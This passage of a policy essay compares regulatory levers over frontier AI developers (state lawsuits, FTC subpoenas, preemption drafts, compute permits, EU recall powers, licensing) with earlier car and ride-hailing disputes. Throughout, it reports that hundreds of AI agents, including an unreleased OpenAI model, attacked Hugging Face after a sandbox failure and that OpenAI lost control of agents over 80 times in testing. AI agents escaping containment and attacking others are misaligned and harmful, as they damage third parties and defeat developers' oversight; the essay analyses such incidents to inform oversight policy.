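California Attorney General Rob Bonta used older laws to sue OpenAI on November 16, for unfair competition and public nuisance. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. According to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026), OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab had identified.

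The FTC also relied on a general law, using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By early December, the FTC did not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law.

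A company cannot escape these general laws by showing that its model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, or that it never released the model. But the laws do not specify in advance which safeguards are enough, so a company acting in good faith has less guidance and a better fair-notice defence. The FTC would also have to connect a failed sandbox to consumers, which is easiest if the company misled them about its safeguards.

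### Challenges to the laws themselves

Some developers accept that a law covers them but argue that it is invalid. In December 2025, xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires generative AI developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports California's reply that the law requires only factual and commercial information and does not force companies to reveal trade secrets. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI also sued on April 9, 2026, to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act.

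A win for xAI against AB 2013 could free every developer from the disclosure requirement. To bring such a suit, a company usually has to show that the law threatens it, which makes it awkward to also argue that the law does not apply to it.

Federal preemption could end disputes over state AI laws without settling whether those laws cover a developer's deployments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 11, 2025 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to act.

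A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but it would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By mid-November Congress had not passed a comprehensive bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one. Smith expects state laws to keep differing after the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

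While Congress is undecided, a developer may reasonably hope that a state rule will disappear before anyone enforces it. Tesla is in a similar position with the brake pedal requirement. The Senate draft would replace state rules with a stronger federal power. Preempting them without a replacement would leave only general laws, such as those the FTC enforces.

### What could work like a vehicle registration

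No American regulator has a general power over frontier models like California's power to revoke the registrations of Uber's cars. However, regulators, suppliers or customers could withhold several other things that developers need.

| What the developer needs | Who could withhold it | What would stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Agencies that issue power and building permits | Training and use at that site | The permits concern pollution or safety at the site, not the model |
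| Cloud access | Cloud companies | Work on rented computers | The largest developers have their own data centres |
| App stores | Apple and Google | New downloads | Websites and internal use continue |
| Government contracts | The agencies that buy the model | Sales to those agencies | The agencies may depend on the model |
| Access to the EU market | The European Commission | Sales in the EU | Internal use and sales elsewhere continue |

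Computing capacity is the closest match in practice, since a model cannot run without it. But an air regulator would be misusing its authority if it refused a turbine permit because it objected to a chatbot. Lawmakers would have to create a computing licence with AI safety conditions, and they would again have to define who needs one.

The Pentagon's support for xAI in the Southaven case suggests that government contracts are a less reliable means of oversight. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

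The EU has the clearest legal power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It has had that power only since August 2026, and a company could respond by leaving the European market, as DeepSeek initially did in Italy.

OpenAI badly needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its change from a company controlled by a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, including a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. Transport for London similarly used a short licence to change Uber's management. But most AI companies will never need such permission, and a state cannot plan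 its oversight around corporate restructurings.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that could face it. A court could find several violations, and customers might care that a company broke the law, but the fine alone is unlikely to delay a valuable launch.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

A regulator can order a company to park its cars, but it can't recall a model once the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy them and run the model on other computers. Suspending the developer's permission would stop future releases but leave those copies working, so the Commission's power to recall a model is useful mainly for models that the provider runs on its own servers.

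Officials also cannot see how developers use their models internally. Anyone could see Uber's Volvos or Tesla's Cybercabs on the street, but only OpenAI knew about many of its 80 or more incidents until it told the attorney general. A rule that depends on outsiders spotting a launch would miss internal use, so reporting duties and whistleblower protections matter more than they do for cars. SB 53 has both, but its reporting duty did not clearly cover the best-known incident.

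Time to compliance is a less useful measure when an attack can end before a regulator acts. California took a week to stop Uber, and the Hugging Face attack was over in less than half that time. An order issued afterwards could prevent a second attack, but preventing the first would have required better containment before the test began.

Some lessons from cars and platforms apply to frontier models. Uber and Tesla disputed what their cars could do or were designed to do, whereas an auditor could check whether a model meets a computation threshold. The argument that a tool is too general to be covered also fails under SB 53, because generality is part of its definition of a frontier model. However, better training methods could produce a dangerous model below a numerical threshold. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models might need further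 legislation.

### Prior approval for frontier models

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed prior approval to a US Senate committee in May 2023. He suggested a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, has requested an injunction against OpenAI that would impose a similar restriction. The Senate draft's power to block unsafe models would be weaker than licensing if companies could release any model the government did not object to.

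The earlier disputes give some support to requiring a licence. Requiring permission first gave California immediate power over Cruise and gave Utah regular data from Nolla. A licence would also make the developer wait while officials decide whether a rule applies. That wait matters more for published weights than for cars, because their release can't be reversed.

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues for starting with mandatory transparency instead, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A licensing agency that checked only the paperwork, as California's DMV did for self-driving test permits, would give AI developers an official endorsement without making their models safer. Licensing could also favour the largest companies, which have the money for a long wait, as Amazon did while Zoox sought its exemption.

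Bailey's approach depends on companies disclosing what matters, and California says OpenAI has refused to do that even under subpoena. Transparency rules therefore need inspections or audits, as well as penalties large enough to deter companies from hiding incidents.

The hardest choice for supporters of licensing is when to require the licence. If a developer needs one only before release, officials can test the finished model, but the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not yet released. If a developer needs one before training, officials have to decide before anyone knows what the model can do. They could instead license the testing environment, checking its sandbox and monitoring before a developer turns off a model's safeguards. That would have addressed the July failure more directly than a review at release, without requiring officials to predict the model's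 abilities exactly.
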